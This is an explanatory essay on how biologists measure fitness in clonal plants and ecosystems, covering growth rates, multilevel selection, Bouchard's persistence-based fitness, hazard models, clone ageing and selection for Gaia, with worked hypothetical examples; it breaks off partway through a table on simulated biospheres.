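The exponent *z* sets how much size matters. If *z* is 1, one ramet of 10 units and two ramets of 5 units both score 10. If *z* is 2, the single large ramet scores 100 and the two small ones score 50. If *z* is 0.5, the large one scores about 3.2 and the small ones about 4.5. A large *z* suits a crowded site where big plants take more than their share of light, and a small *z* suits a site where big plants are more likely to die over winter. Counting modules ignores size, and weighing the clone assumes that *z* is 1, so both methods need evidence of how size affects a ramet's prospects.

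### The likeness to group selection

Counting modules closely resembles multilevel selection of the first kind, in which a group's fitness depends on how many offspring its members produce. If a clone is the group and its stems are the members, λ is the average stem's contribution to next year's population. D then scores higher than E because its stems contribute more on average.

The analogy is most useful when the stems in a group differ. Clarke imagines ramets joined at the root, where some (givers) make resources for a common stock and others (takers) only draw from it. Suppose one group of 100 stems has 90 givers and 10 takers, and another has 10 givers and 90 takers. In the first group, the givers have a λ of 1.10 and the takers 1.15. In the second, which makes few resources, the givers have a λ of 0.90 and the takers 0.95.

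Takers beat givers by 0.05 in both groups. Yet after a year the givers have increased from 100 to 108 overall, while the takers have fallen from 100 to 97. Most of the givers live in the group that is thriving. The equation published by George Price in 1970, in its multilevel form, separates the two effects. If stems breed true,

average fitness × change in the takers' share = average covariance within groups + covariance between groups.

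Each covariance measures how closely being a taker goes with high fitness. Here the covariance is +0.0045 within groups and −0.032 between them, for a total of −0.0275. Dividing this total by the average fitness of 1.025 gives a fall of 2.7 percentage points in the takers' share, from 50 to 47.3 per cent.

Clarke uses the equation to show that counting at a single level causes mistakes, which differ by level. A biologist who records only whole genets misses any selection among the stems and may predict the wrong amount of change. Recording only stems gives the right amount, but the biologist may misread the cause and conclude that taking resources is bad for the stem that does it.

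λ resembles group selection less when a clone's stems are identical. The covariance within the clone is then zero, so all the selection is between clones. On the genet view, this is ordinary selection among individuals of different sizes. If suckers count as growth, the clone also has no members to leave offspring, and only the arithmetic of group selection still applies. There is little evidence of heritable differences among Pando's stems, which suggests that the resemblance is weak in its case.

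Under multilevel selection of the first kind, E's seedlings count towards the fitness of the stems that bore them, even though they live outside the clone and have another parent. Including them is correct when measuring total descendants, but not when measuring the size of the collective, which is shrinking. A growth score should therefore give two values of λ whenever there are seedlings, one for the original body and one for all its descendants. For E, these are 0.99 and 1.02.

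### Crowding, shared resources and collapse

No clone can keep up a λ of 1.05 for long. At Pando's density, D's 100 stems would start on about 900 square metres. They would cover 12 hectares after one century and nearly 1,600 after two, about 37 times Pando's area. Smith and colleagues point out that density regulates every biological population, because high fitness raises density and high density then lowers fitness. Pando's growth rate must have been close to zero for most of its life. If it took 12,000 years (the bottom of the revised range) to grow from one stem to 47,000, its λ averaged only 1.0009.

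Van Kleunen, Fischer and Schmid (2001), in *Effects of intraspecific competition on size variation and reproductive allocation*, grew clones of *Ranunculus reptans*, a relative of the creeping buttercup, in 32 trays at two densities. After four months, the clones at low density had 155 per cent more rosettes than those at high density. The same plant can therefore have a high or a low λ depending on how crowded it is, so a comparison between clones is fair only at similar densities.

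Crowding may also change which traits do well. In another experiment, van Kleunen, Fischer and Schmid kept 16 lines of the plant at low density and 16 at high density for three sexual generations, then grew them all without competition. The high-density lines branched 7.7 per cent less often and had slightly longer gaps between rosettes, but had not shifted towards either seeds or clonal growth. The response was small, though three generations is a short time.

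Growth is also harder to interpret when connected ramets exchange water and food, which botanists call *physiological integration*. A stem that feeds a sucker lowers its own growth and raises the sucker's, so the λ of either one is a poor guide to its own abilities. Clarke describes some plants in which resources flow to struggling ramets, which evens out their fitness, and others in which they flow to the strongest. In goldenrod, for example, sister ramets compete for nutrients from their parent, and the large ones do better. Measuring the total growth of a clone avoids having to work out which ramet fed which, so it is safer to compare integrated clones than the stems within one.

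Even for a whole clone, the benefit of integration can depend on when we measure it. *The quantitative assessment of the benefits of physiological integration in clonal plants* (Chesson and Peterson, 2002) uses the relative growth rate of the genet as an approximate measure of fitness, and compares clones in patchy and uniform conditions. In its simple models, sharing between a good site and a poor one can help the clone at first but harm it later.

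A made-up case shows why. A clone has 50 stems on good ground, where λ is 1.10, and 50 on poor ground, where it is 0.90. Sharing changes these rates to 1.07 and 0.98. After one year the sharing clone is ahead, with 102.5 stems to 100. If the rates stay fixed, the lead is gone by about the eighth year, and after 50 years the sharing clone has only a quarter as many stems as it would have without sharing. By then nearly all the growth comes from the good ground, where sharing has slowed it. A one-season experiment could therefore easily find a benefit that would not last. Chesson and Peterson add that this reversal need not happen if each site has something the other lacks, such as light in one and water in the other, or if the clone has stopped growing overall.

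Growth can also conceal a coming collapse. Li and colleagues expect their dune shrub to lose its dominance within 20 to 35 years, as the vegetation thickens and other species compete for water and nutrients. At a λ of 1.32, it would instead multiply about 260-fold in 20 years. Lin and colleagues discuss an *extinction debt*, in which clonal growth sustains a population that can no longer reproduce sexually but only delays its extinction. Growth may even cause the collapse. Clarke cites a model in which the branches of a tree each have a high λ but compete so strongly that they overgrow and the trunk collapses.

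An average can hide this kind of risk even when we know about it. If clone D had a 1 per cent chance each year of a disease killing every stem at once, its expected λ would drop only from 1.05 to about 1.04, and its expected multiplication over a century would still be 48-fold. But 63 per cent of such clones would be dead by then, and the average would be high only because the survivors had grown 131-fold. Gardner and Mangel allow for this by giving the whole genet its own chance of death, separate from that of each ramet. In their model, high mortality of either kind favours seeds, which still count towards fitness if the clone that made them dies.

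## Measuring fitness by persistence

A clone's growth rate does not measure how likely the whole clone is to die, so a fitness score must also include the clone's chance of surviving to some later date. Bouchard goes further and argues that fitness is this chance, and that growth and offspring matter because they help a lineage last. He developed the argument in his 2004 Duke University doctoral thesis, *Evolution, Fitness and the Struggle for Persistence*, and in papers published in 2008 and 2011.

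### Bouchard's definition

Bouchard starts from *ecological fitness*, or how well an organism's traits suit its environment. *Fitness*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Bouchard and the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, takes a version of this idea from Daniel Dennett, in which one organism is fitter than another if its traits more fully solve the "design problems" of its environment. For example, thick bark helps a tree survive fire, and deep roots help it survive drought.

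It is hard to turn this into a number. Every feature of the environment that affects survival poses a problem of its own, and nobody knows how to list them all or weigh bark against roots. This is partly why biologists preferred to count offspring. Bouchard (2008), in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, proposed a measure that does not depend on offspring. He treats persistence as the overarching problem, and compares lineages by how likely they are to solve it:

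X is fitter than Y if X has a higher propensity than Y to persist for a time Z.

A propensity is a tendency that may or may not show itself, as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Treating fitness as a propensity matters because if "fit" meant only "has survived", saying that a grove survived because it was fit would explain nothing. Suppose one grove has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century and its neighbour has a 50 per cent chance. The first is fitter, even if by bad luck it burns down in its second year.

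The lineage may be a chain of parents and offspring or, as Papale explains, a single entity that continues to exist without reproducing. Reproduction is therefore one of several ways to persist. Clone C, for example, persists through its two seedlings.

Bouchard also replaces populations and individuals with *ensembles* and *parts*. Papale's two reasons for the change are that "population" suggests a group of similar members, which excludes many mixed systems, and that biologists usually assume the members of a population reproduce. The parts of an ensemble need only tend to last or perish together. An aspen grove is an ensemble whose parts are trunks. As on the ramet view, the grove could evolve as better trunks replace worse ones.

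Whether parts share a fate depends on the threat, as with the broken coral, so anyone using Bouchard's measure has to say what would count as the end of the ensemble.

### Descendants, extinction and energy

Similar ideas are much older. In 1953 the geneticist J. M. Thoday defined fitness as the probability of leaving descendants after a very long time, such as 100 million years. A type that suits only today's conditions will score badly over such a period, so Thoday gave weight to the capacity to evolve. But he also thought stable ecological conditions often help life to persist, as Peacock (2011) notes in *The three faces of ecological fitness*. Bouchard's definition is more practical because it leaves the period open as Z, and no one can estimate a grove's prospects over 100 million years.

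In 1984 William Cooper proposed expected time to extinction as the fundamental measure of fitness. This measure does not require choosing a time period, but a few very long survivors can raise the average for a type that usually dies young.

The biologist Leigh Van Valen wanted a theory covering whole communities, and measured fitness by energy. He suggested describing natural selection as "expected differential expansion" instead of differential reproduction. Expansion means gaining control of more resources or energy, with or without gaining territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that offspring counts remain useful on this account because, in a sexual species with separate generations, they are a good proxy for the energy a type controls.

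Bouchard's thesis criticised Van Valen's measure for handling efficiency poorly. In an invented example, grove P captures 100 units of energy a year and needs 90 to maintain itself, while grove Q captures 80 and needs 50. P is fitter by Van Valen's measure because it controls more energy. But a drought that cut both groves' intake by a fifth would leave P with 80 units, 10 fewer than it needs, and Q with 64, 14 more than it needs. In a measure of persistence, Q's lower needs would count in its favour.

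Peacock defines fitness as whatever traits explain survival, including the ability to cooperate and to build up an ecosystem's supply of usable energy. Energy therefore contributes to fitness but isn't the measure of it. Comparing numbers of offspring would miss some gains in survival. An organism that enriches its ecosystem may benefit its competitors as much as itself, so its chance of survival rises while its share of the population stays the same.

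### Aspens, termites and causes

Bouchard's main example is the suckering aspen. In a passage that Papale quotes, he argues that a grove's shared roots let it take over ground faster than other species can, and that it survives for thousands of years by growing larger rather than by producing more groves. He compares the grove to one large tree that looks like a forest. He argues that if suckering is an adaptation, a measure that counts only new trees grown from seed will miss what suckering is for.

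The example makes a good case for measuring persistence, but a defender of offspring counts could reply that suckers may keep a genet alive until one of the rare years when its seeds can establish, so survival matters because it leads to reproduction. To rule out this explanation, we would need a clone with no prospect of setting good seed, and even then its ancestors might have evolved suckering while they still reproduced sexually.

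Colonial insects raise a different problem. Some termites cultivate a fungus that helps digest their food, and they live in mounds that affect the flow of air and moisture. A colony's success depends on the insects, the fungus and the mound together. For a colony of one species, a biologist could count copies of its genes instead of counting colonies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the success of alleles will not track all of the change in a termite colony, because the termites and fungus have separate genes and the mound has none.

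The termite example shows that gene counts can leave out part of an adapting system. It gives weaker support to measuring fitness by persistence, because termite colonies produce winged young that found new colonies, which biologists could count. The two measures would differ if a better mound doubled a colony's life without increasing the number of colonies it founded.

Bouchard concludes from such cases that explanations by natural selection have to cite causes. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew argue instead that fitness, as population models use it, is a statistic that measures evolutionary change without causing it. But a single grove has no population of groves to average over. To explain why it lasted, we have to describe what its traits did, such as moving water to stems on dry ground or shading out competing plants.

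Bouchard and Rosenberg's encyclopedia entry also argues that census data alone cannot distinguish fitness from luck. Suppose earlier censuses suggest that two types should leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, but in the next generation they leave equal numbers. The estimate may have been wrong, or chance may have changed the outcome. We cannot determine which from more past census data, because chance may have affected those figures too. We need independent evidence of how each type's traits help it in its environment.

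Inferring fitness from outcomes is harder for long-lived collectives because there are few events to count. If one of two groves burns down, that alone is almost no evidence of which was fitter. Knowing that the survivor resprouts from deeper roots would tell us more. This is a strong reason to study causes, but it applies equally to offspring counts, so it is not a reason to prefer persistence as a measure.

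### Hazard and survival

The *hazard*, *h*, is the rate at which an entity that has lasted until now is lost. If *h* is 0.02 a year, a grove that is alive today has roughly a 2 per cent chance of dying in the next year. To survive a century it must survive every year in turn, so its chance is about 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 13 per cent. Dividing the century into ever shorter steps gives the exact formula. The chance of surviving to time *t* is

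*S*(*t*) = exp(−*H*(*t*)),

where *H*(*t*) is the accumulated hazard, the sum of the hazard over all the time up to *t*. With a constant hazard *H*(*t*) is *ht*, so the grove's chance of lasting a century is exp(−2), or 13.5 per cent.

*S*(*Z*) expresses Bouchard's measure as a number. The choice of *Z* can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical example, clones of type X have a constant hazard of 0.02 a year. Clones of type Y have a hazard of 0.10 a year for their first ten years, while they are small, and 0.005 a year after that.

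| Years since founding | X surviving | Y surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 37% |
| 63 | 28% | 28% |
| 100 | 14% | 23% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 3% |

X is fitter over any period shorter than about 63 years, and Y is fitter over any longer one. They are equally fit when their accumulated hazards are equal. After *t* years, X's accumulated hazard is 0.02*t*, and Y's is 1 from the first ten years plus 0.005 for each year since.

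The problem remains when we use averages. Cooper's expected time to extinction is 50 years for X and about 80 for Y, so Y ranks higher. But half of the Y clones die within 7 years, while half of the X clones survive at least 35. Y's average is higher because the few clones that get through the dangerous decade live for another 200 years on average.

A persistence score also depends on when measurement starts. Among clones that have already reached year 10, 64 per cent of Y and 17 per cent of X will survive to year 100. A botanist who tracks only established clones will find Y much safer than X, but will miss the period when most Y clones die. Reports of persistence scores should therefore include whether survival was measured from founding or from a later stage.

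Researchers should be able to justify the period they choose, and it should be long enough to include the threats that matter. If a severe fire comes once in 150 years on average, a 20-year study has about a seven in eight chance of containing no fire, in which case it will mostly measure how well the clones cope with ordinary years. For a plant that depends on occasional reproduction, the period should also include an opportunity to reproduce. *Establishment, persistence, and growth of aspen (Populus tremuloides) seedlings* describes establishment from seed as extremely rare in the Rocky Mountains, although new genets have appeared periodically over roughly the last 12,000 years. A score covering a few decades could easily miss every such episode. If two survival curves cross within the range of reasonable periods, reporting both is better than choosing a winner.

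The same scale can compare a lineage that reproduces with one that only persists. Suppose each clone of type R has a hazard of 0.02 a year and founds new clones at the same rate, so it leaves one offspring on average. Type N never reproduces, but its hazard is only 0.005 a year. If all clones live and die independently, the chance that an R lineage still has a living member after *t* years is 1/(1 + 0.02*t*).

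After a century, 61 per cent of N lineages and 33 per cent of R lineages survive. After 1,000 years, the figures are 0.7 and 4.8 per cent. The usual measure, *W*, ranks R above N over any period because it scores R at 1 and N at 0. On Bouchard's measure, N is fitter over periods shorter than about 466 years. Reproduction helps less if the offspring grow so near the parent that one fire can kill them all.

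A falling hazard can also mislead, because a group's hazard can fall without any member becoming safer. Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, simulated 5,000 entities that neither changed nor reproduced. Each had a fixed chance of surviving a round, drawn at random from between 0 and 99 per cent. From this set-up we can calculate that about half should die in the first round, but only about a tenth of those left should die in the tenth round. The group's hazard falls because the fragile members die first.

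Y's hazard might fall for the same reason. Young clones may become safer as they root more deeply, or Y may be a mixture of fragile and robust clones, and the survival curve would look the same in either case. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow individual clones and check whether those that grew became safer than similar ones that did not.

### When growth makes a clone safer

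If larger clones are safer, growth and persistence are connected. A simple model assumes that a clone grows at a rate *g* and that its hazard falls in proportion to its size, from a starting value *h*₀. After *t* years the hazard is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ exp(−*gt*).

The accumulated hazard is then (*h*₀/*g*)(1 − exp(−*gt*)). It keeps rising, but never passes *h*₀/*g*, because each year adds less than the one before. The chance of lasting indefinitely is therefore

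exp(−*h*₀/*g*).

The following figures are an illustration with *h*₀ at 0.05 a year, and do not describe any real species.

| Growth rate *g* | Surviving 10 years | Surviving 100 years | Lasting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 64% | 12% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 67% | 37% | 37% |

Growth makes little difference to survival over ten years but a large difference over a hundred. At the higher growth rate, almost all losses occur in the first century. Long-run survival depends only on the ratio *h*₀/*g*, so halving a clone's starting hazard has the same effect as doubling its growth rate.

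Some evidence suggests that size protects clones. De Witte and Stöcklin report that Tanner found a positive correlation between a genet's size and its expected remaining life, though this could partly reflect good sites, where clones both grow large and live long. They also cite Eriksson's prediction, for three clonal species, that populations of more than 250 ramets could last much longer than 50 years even while shrinking.

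One mechanism is that a clone with many stems is unlikely to lose them all if they die independently. When each stem dies at a rate *d* and produces suckers at a higher rate *b*, the chance that a clone of *n* stems ever dies out is (*d*/*b*)ⁿ. At clone D's rates from the discussion of growth (*d* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10), a clone that starts as one stem has a 50 per cent chance of dying out, and one with ten stems has a 0.1 per cent chance. Beyond a few dozen stems, the only serious danger is an event that kills many at once.

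More stems give little protection against some of these shared threats. A single landslide is less likely to destroy a larger grove, but the grove is no safer from a disease that kills its genotype. Suppose such a disease adds a constant hazard of 0.001 a year to the faster-growing clone in the table. The clone then has about a 14 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, about a 0.002 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, and zero chance of lasting indefinitely.

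Limits to growth have a similar effect. A clone that grows at 0.05 a year reaches 100 times its starting size in 92 years. If it then runs out of room, its hazard stays at a hundredth of the original, or 0.0005 a year, and it lasts another 2,000 years on average. "Lasting indefinitely" is therefore best read as surviving the early years, when the hazard is highest. After that, a clone's lifespan depends on the hazard that growth cannot remove, which researchers would need to estimate separately.

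### How old clones are

Estimating such low hazards takes very long studies or reliable ages. Published ages vary widely. Peacock writes that some aspen groves may be up to a million years old, while the oldest aspen in de Witte and Stöcklin's survey of published estimates is about 12,000.

The direct methods are counting annual growth rings, radiocarbon dating old wood, counting the yearly segments that some plants leave as they grow, and watching marked plots for decades. De Witte and Stöcklin found that these methods rarely give a life span above 200 years. The methods can date only tissue that still exists and clearly belongs to the genet, so they systematically underestimate the age of a plant whose oldest parts have rotted away.

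Indirect methods usually divide a genet's size by its yearly spread. Researchers first use DNA to find out which stems belong together. The results are often much higher:

| Plant | Oldest age from rings (years) | Oldest age after mapping with DNA (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Black spruce | 300 | 1,800 |
| Savin juniper | 67–70 | 770–2,940 |
| Alpenrose (*Rhododendron ferrugineum*) | 202 | 300 |
| Wood anemone | more than 5 | 190–320 |

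Different studies measured different plants, so some of the gap may be real. The age calculation for the wood anemone starts from its largest genet, which was 12 metres across. If the genet spread outwards from the centre, its edge had moved 600 centimetres, which would take about 194 years at 3.1 centimetres a year and about 316 years at 1.9. The juniper's range is nearly fourfold because its estimated growth rate runs from 1.8 to 6.8 centimetres a year.

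These ranges understate the uncertainty. A growth rate measured over a few recent years may not apply to earlier centuries, when climate and competition were different. A genet may also have shrunk and regrown, or lost its oldest parts. Laboratory errors can cause one genet to be counted as several, or several as one. De Witte and Stöcklin therefore consider age estimates less accurate than size estimates.

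Researchers can estimate a plant's age from its somatic mutations without relying on its size. Ally and colleagues obtained the 12,000-year age for aspen this way, and others used mutations to trace an elm clone, with stems as far apart as Spain and Britain, back to Roman times. But mutations do not accumulate reliably with age in every species. A study of bristlecone pines between 23 and 4,713 years old, whose rings give an independent age, found no build-up of mutations with age. The method's other difficulties also arose with Pando.

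Even an accurate record age is a poor measure of hazard, because the age of the oldest clone found depends on how many clones researchers examine. Suppose new clones appear steadily and each has a hazard of 0.01 a year, which gives an average life of a century. The oldest of 10 clones will be about 290 years old on average, and the oldest of 1,000 about 750. One species may therefore have an older record than another only because botanists have examined more of its clones.

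The age of a famous old clone is a poor estimate of how long its type usually lasts, because botanists study it for being old. If clones face a constant hazard of death of 0.0005 a year, they live 2,000 years on average, but about one in 400 lasts 12,000 years. A region that had several hundred established clones 12,000 years ago could easily still have one of them.

The hazard is the number of deaths divided by the total time at risk. If researchers follow 500 genets for ten years and 25 die, the hazard is 25 deaths in 5,000 genet-years, or 0.005 a year, with a standard error of 0.001. If none die, the hazard is probably below 3/5,000, or 0.0006 a year, since a higher hazard would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing no deaths. If they follow a single clone for 50 years and it survives, the hazard could still be as high as about 0.06 a year.

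Few researchers have collected such data. De Witte and Stöcklin describe a review of 71 herbaceous perennials whose calculated life spans ran from 4 to about 1,000 years. In that review, 86 per cent of the models for clonal plants followed ramets. Such models estimate how long shoots last, but a genet can long outlive all its current shoots. De Witte and Stöcklin recommend measuring the size and age of every genet in a population instead of looking for the oldest.

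### Sudden and steady change

A hazard estimated under one set of conditions may not hold under another. In *Effects of Clonal Reproduction on Evolutionary Lag and Evolutionary Rescue*, Orive, Barfield and colleagues (2017) simulated populations that divided their reproductive effort between sex and cloning. Each organism had a trait influenced by ten genes, and a juvenile was more likely to reach adulthood the closer its trait was to the best value for the environment. The team then changed that best value, either all at once or slightly each generation, and recorded how often the population survived.

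The score therefore measured persistence, as in Bouchard's definition. But it measured the persistence of a population with room for 256 breeding adults, in which each clonal offspring counted as a new individual. The results are about lineages that clone themselves, so they apply only indirectly to a single grove that spreads.

The team ran each case 400 times for 1,000 time steps after a sudden jump in conditions. Populations that put more effort into cloning were more likely to survive, because the few individuals suited to the new conditions could pass on their whole genotype, while sex would have broken up the successful combination. After an even larger jump, every population eventually died out.

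The advantage reversed when a clonal offspring took 50 per cent more effort to produce than a sexual one, because cloning then meant fewer offspring. It also shrank when the population had been cloning before the jump, because it then had less genetic variation. For the largest jumps, such populations did worse than those that relied more on sex.

Under steady change, cloning lowered the chance of survival even when it carried no extra penalty. The population used up the variation it began with and then needed new combinations of genes, which sex supplies. Populations with more cloning fell further behind the changing conditions. In the main simulations, mutations were also 100 times rarer in clonal reproduction, but cloning was still harmful when the rates were equal. Raising the share of sexual reproduction from zero to 20 per cent greatly increased the rate of change that a population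 could survive, and further increases added much less.

Longer adult life had similarly mixed effects. When half of the adults survived each time step, the simulated populations coped better with a sudden jump, because their numbers fell more slowly and they had more time to adapt. Under steady change, they persisted for less time, because old adults occupied places that better-suited juveniles could have taken and kept breeding with genotypes that suited past conditions.

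## Tracking an ecosystem whose members are replaced

Pando's stems each last about a century, but botanists can still identify the clone because new stems carry the old genotype. An ecosystem has no genotype to check. Species disappear from a reef or forest and others arrive, and after a few centuries few of the original species may be left. We cannot estimate an ecosystem's hazard until we decide what would have to disappear for it to count as lost.

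An animal replaces much of its material and remains the same animal. Meynell and Lopez (2025), in *Gaia*, quote Godfrey-Smith's description of organisms as systems that maintain their structure "despite turnover of material". Replacement is harder to track in an ecosystem because the new members often come from elsewhere and belong to unrelated species, whereas an animal's new cells descend from its old ones. Similarly, we pick up our gut microbes from many sources, and the species vary from person to person, but they do much the same jobs in everyone.

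### What an observer could follow

In a 2014 paper, Bouchard extends his argument from termites and their fungus to whole ecosystems, which he thinks can evolve as *emergent individuals*. An observer who accepts this would follow the integrated system, listing its living and non-living parts and noting whether they still depend on one another. The system ends when its parts stop depending on one another, even if most of its species survive separately.

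The biologist W. Ford Doolittle suggested in 2017 that selection could act on a *clade*, which is a species together with all its descendants. A clade cannot reproduce, because anything descended from it is by definition part of it. It can only gain species, lose species or die out. An observer would record how many species it has, where they live and when the last one disappears.

Palaeontologists already keep records like this. *A Chemostat Model for Evolution by Persistence* (Neto and Doolittle, 2022) cites a survey of molluscs from the end of the Cretaceous, which found that mass extinctions favoured clades with geographically widespread species. It also cites a study of 30,074 living and 19,992 fossil genera of marine animals, which found that clades with ecologically varied species were better protected against extinction.

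Neto and Doolittle explain clade selection by analogy with a one-litre vessel that holds a billion bacteria. Fresh liquid flows in, and the outflow carries away half the cells after each round of division. Any cell and all its descendants form a *subclone*. Eventually one subclone will make up the whole population, even if all the cells divide equally well. By the standard formula for chance replacement, this would take about four billion rounds on average.

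A mutation that speeds up division makes a subclone more likely to take over. We can describe this as cells reproducing faster or as a subclone lasting because it grows. But the two descriptions are not equivalent, because a subclone whose cells tend to stick to the vessel wall, where the outflow does not remove them, could outlast the others even if its cells divide more slowly.

Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen (2018) proposed tracking a pattern of interaction that successive species re-create, an idea they summarized as "it's the song, not the singer". In the nitrogen cycle, some microbes take nitrogen from the air, others turn it into ammonium or nitrate, and others return it to the air. These steps continue even as the species that carry them out change. An observer tracking this pattern would record which steps still take place and which organisms perform them.

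*Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants* describes Doolittle and Inkpen's view that a cycle "recruits" the organisms that carry out its steps. A chemical produced by one step is food for any organism able to use it, so organisms with the genes to do so appear and multiply. The cycle therefore affects which genes become common. This is difficult to test because we would need to know which genes would have evolved without the cycle, and we can't rerun the history of life.

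Finally, Lenton, Kohler and colleagues (2021), in *Survival of the Systems*, propose following self-perpetuating *feedback cycles*, which are closed loops of cause and effect that involve life. Peat moss, for example, makes soil wet and acidic, which keeps out trees and leaves room for more moss. Each cycle has a strength and a sign (whether it amplifies or damps a change), and neither is a property of any single component. They define a system by the set of cycles that give it its identity. The system begins when that identity arises and collapses when it is lost, and its persistence is the time between.

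An observer of feedback cycles therefore has to measure how strong a loop is as well as whether it exists. For recycling, suppose a fraction *r* of a nutrient returns to living things after each use. Each unit that enters from outside is then used

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

times on average. Lenton, Kohler and colleagues give global recycling ratios of about 10 for sulphur and more than 1,000 for phosphorus. On this formula, about 90 per cent of the sulphur and more than 99.9 per cent of the phosphorus returns each time.

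### One reef, four records

Coral reefs have a recycling loop of this kind. Corals and seaweeds release dissolved organic matter, which most animals cannot eat. Sponges absorb it and shed particles and dead cells, which feed other members of the reef. Lenton, Kohler and colleagues call this the *sponge loop*.

Consider an invented reef that biologists survey for 120 years. At the start a branching coral dominates, and 80 per cent of the organic matter returns after each use. Three changes follow:

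- In year 30 a disease removes the branching coral from the reef, and an unrelated boulder coral takes its place.
- In year 60 a new sponge displaces the old one. It is less efficient, and the fraction that returns falls to 50 per cent.
- In year 90 a heatwave kills all the coral. Seaweed covers the rock, and the sponges live on what it releases.

| What the observer follows | What the record contains | Result at year 120 |
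|---|---|---|
| Integrated system | Which parts still depend on one another | Lost in year 90 |
| Clade of the branching coral | Its living species and where they are | Alive elsewhere, absent here since year 30 |
| Song | Which steps continue, and which species perform them | Continuing, after three changes of performer |
| Feedback cycle | The sign and strength of the sponge loop | Continuing at two fifths of its original strength |

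The integrated system ends in year 90 only if we treat living coral as essential. That is reasonable, since without coral nothing rebuilds the limestone framework as it erodes. But another biologist could say that the reef has changed state and still exists.

The clade record is accurate but contains little information about the reef. Corals, sponges and seaweeds do not form a clade of their own, so an observer who tracks clades has to follow each lineage separately, over its whole range, and cannot determine how long the reef lasted.

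The song and the feedback cycle give similar results until year 60. The new sponge performs the same step as the old one, so the song is unchanged. But each unit of organic matter is now used twice instead of five times, so a reef that depends on recycling would support much less life. A record of the song alone would not show this. The feedback record could also show a loss in year 90, because Lenton, Kohler and colleagues define a system by several cycles together. If one of the reef's defining cycles needs living coral, the reef has lost its identity even though the sponge loop continues.

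A conservation agency would probably want to track the integrated system, and a chemist studying carbon would want to track the strength of the loop. Either is a sound basis for a survival score if the observer chooses it before the survey begins, because an observer who chooses afterwards can score the same reef as having survived or not.

### Survival and a self-regulating Earth

The largest candidate for a persisting ecosystem is the whole biosphere. In 1974 James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis published the *Gaia hypothesis*, the idea that life and its surroundings form a system that keeps Earth habitable. Doolittle, an early critic, and other evolutionary biologists objected that natural selection could not have produced such a system, because there is only one Earth and it has no offspring.

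By 2014 Doolittle had an answer to this objection, which Hermida and Okasha (2025) describe in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*. He imagines many potentially immortal biospheres that neither reproduce nor compete. Some die by chance. Others happen to acquire a change that makes them more likely to survive, perhaps as a side effect of ordinary selection among their organisms. Over time, biospheres with such changes make up a larger share of the survivors. Doolittle counts this as natural selection, and adds that an old biosphere is likely to have accumulated such changes even if it was the only one.

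In a hypothetical example, 1,000 biospheres start without a stabilising mechanism. Every billion years, each biosphere without one has a 50 per cent chance of dying, and each survivor then has a 10 per cent chance of acquiring a mechanism that cuts that risk to 10 per cent. After four billion years about 109 biospheres are left, and 68 of them, or 62 per cent, have the mechanism. If none had died, only 34 per cent would have acquired it.

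The share of biospheres with the mechanism rises from 34 to 62 per cent only because biospheres without it die. This changes the make-up of a population, but for a single biosphere it changes only what we should believe. If we learn that a biosphere has lasted four billion years, we should think it 62 per cent likely to have the mechanism, though its survival did not produce the mechanism.

Arthur and Nicholson's *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) treats Gaia as a kind of observer effect. Observers can evolve only on a planet that stays habitable long enough, so they will find themselves on one whether or not such planets are common.

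### One system over many trials

*Sequential selection* replaces the imagined population with a single system that passes through many states. An unstable state soon gives way to another, while a stable one lasts. Suppose that nine in ten new states are unstable and last a million years on average, and the tenth is stable and lasts 100 million. For every ten states, the system spends 9 million years in unstable ones and 100 million in a stable one. An observer who arrives at a random time has a 92 per cent chance of finding the system stable, although most of its states are unstable.

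In the 1940s, W. Ross Ashby built a machine from four bomb navigation devices. It randomly rewired its own connections whenever one of four variables left a set range, and kept rewiring them until it reached an arrangement that held the variables steady (Lenton, Daines and colleagues, 2018, *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*).

They apply the idea to Earth in steps. Life begins, and some new kind of organism changes the environment. If the change helps life, life grows until it pushes the environment past the best conditions, which limits further growth, and the system settles down. If the change harms life, the planet may become nearly uninhabitable, for example by freezing over almost completely. Life survives in a few refuges, such as hot springs, and the process starts again.

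This kind of search stops at any state that is stable enough and does not refine it. Whether later states tend to be better depends on what survives each upheaval. *Does Gaia Play Dice?* (2023) therefore distinguishes plain sequential selection from "sequential selection with memory". Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, accepts that if every upheaval erases all trace of the past, there is no overall trend towards stability. Each new state is then independent of the earlier ones, as in the example above.

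Lenton argues that a trend appears when some components carry over. He compares the system to a gas molecule wandering through connected boxes, which spends most of its time in the largest box because that box has the most positions to occupy. A biosphere with many species has more possible arrangements than one with few, and evolution can add more. In a simulation called Tangled Nature, new species occasionally break up an established community. Large and diverse communities are harder to break up, so upheavals become rarer over time on average, though some simulated biospheres still die out.

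Human societies may show the same pattern. According to Lenton, Kohler and colleagues, people in the northern Pueblo region of the American Southwest made at least four successive attempts at a stable political order. Each ended in violence and break-up, but most of the population and its culture survived into the next attempt. A relatively stable order emerged around AD 1300 and lasted until the Spanish invaded two centuries later. Four or five attempts are too few to show whether this stability came from learning or luck.

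### Ten thousand model biospheres

Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative Mechanisms for Gaia*, tested selection by survival in a simulation. They compared three hypotheses and ran 10,000 isolated biospheres for each:

- *Pure chance*, the null hypothesis, in which every biosphere has the same fixed probability of extinction at each time step.
- *Selection by survival*, in which microbes mutate and alter the temperature, which changes the biosphere's probability of extinction but does not affect the microbes' growth.
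- *Feedback*, in which the temperature also affects how fast the microbes grow.

The probability of extinction per step was

*P* = 0.000002 + 0.000002 × *D*,

where *D* is the distance between the actual temperature and the ideal one. All the biospheres in a comparison began at the same distance, and those in the null case stayed there. The survivor counts below are what the fixed probabilities predict for the null case, and the last column describes the simulated result.

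| Starting distance | Null probability per step | Null survivors after 1,000 steps | Null survivors after 10,000 steps | Selection by survival compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
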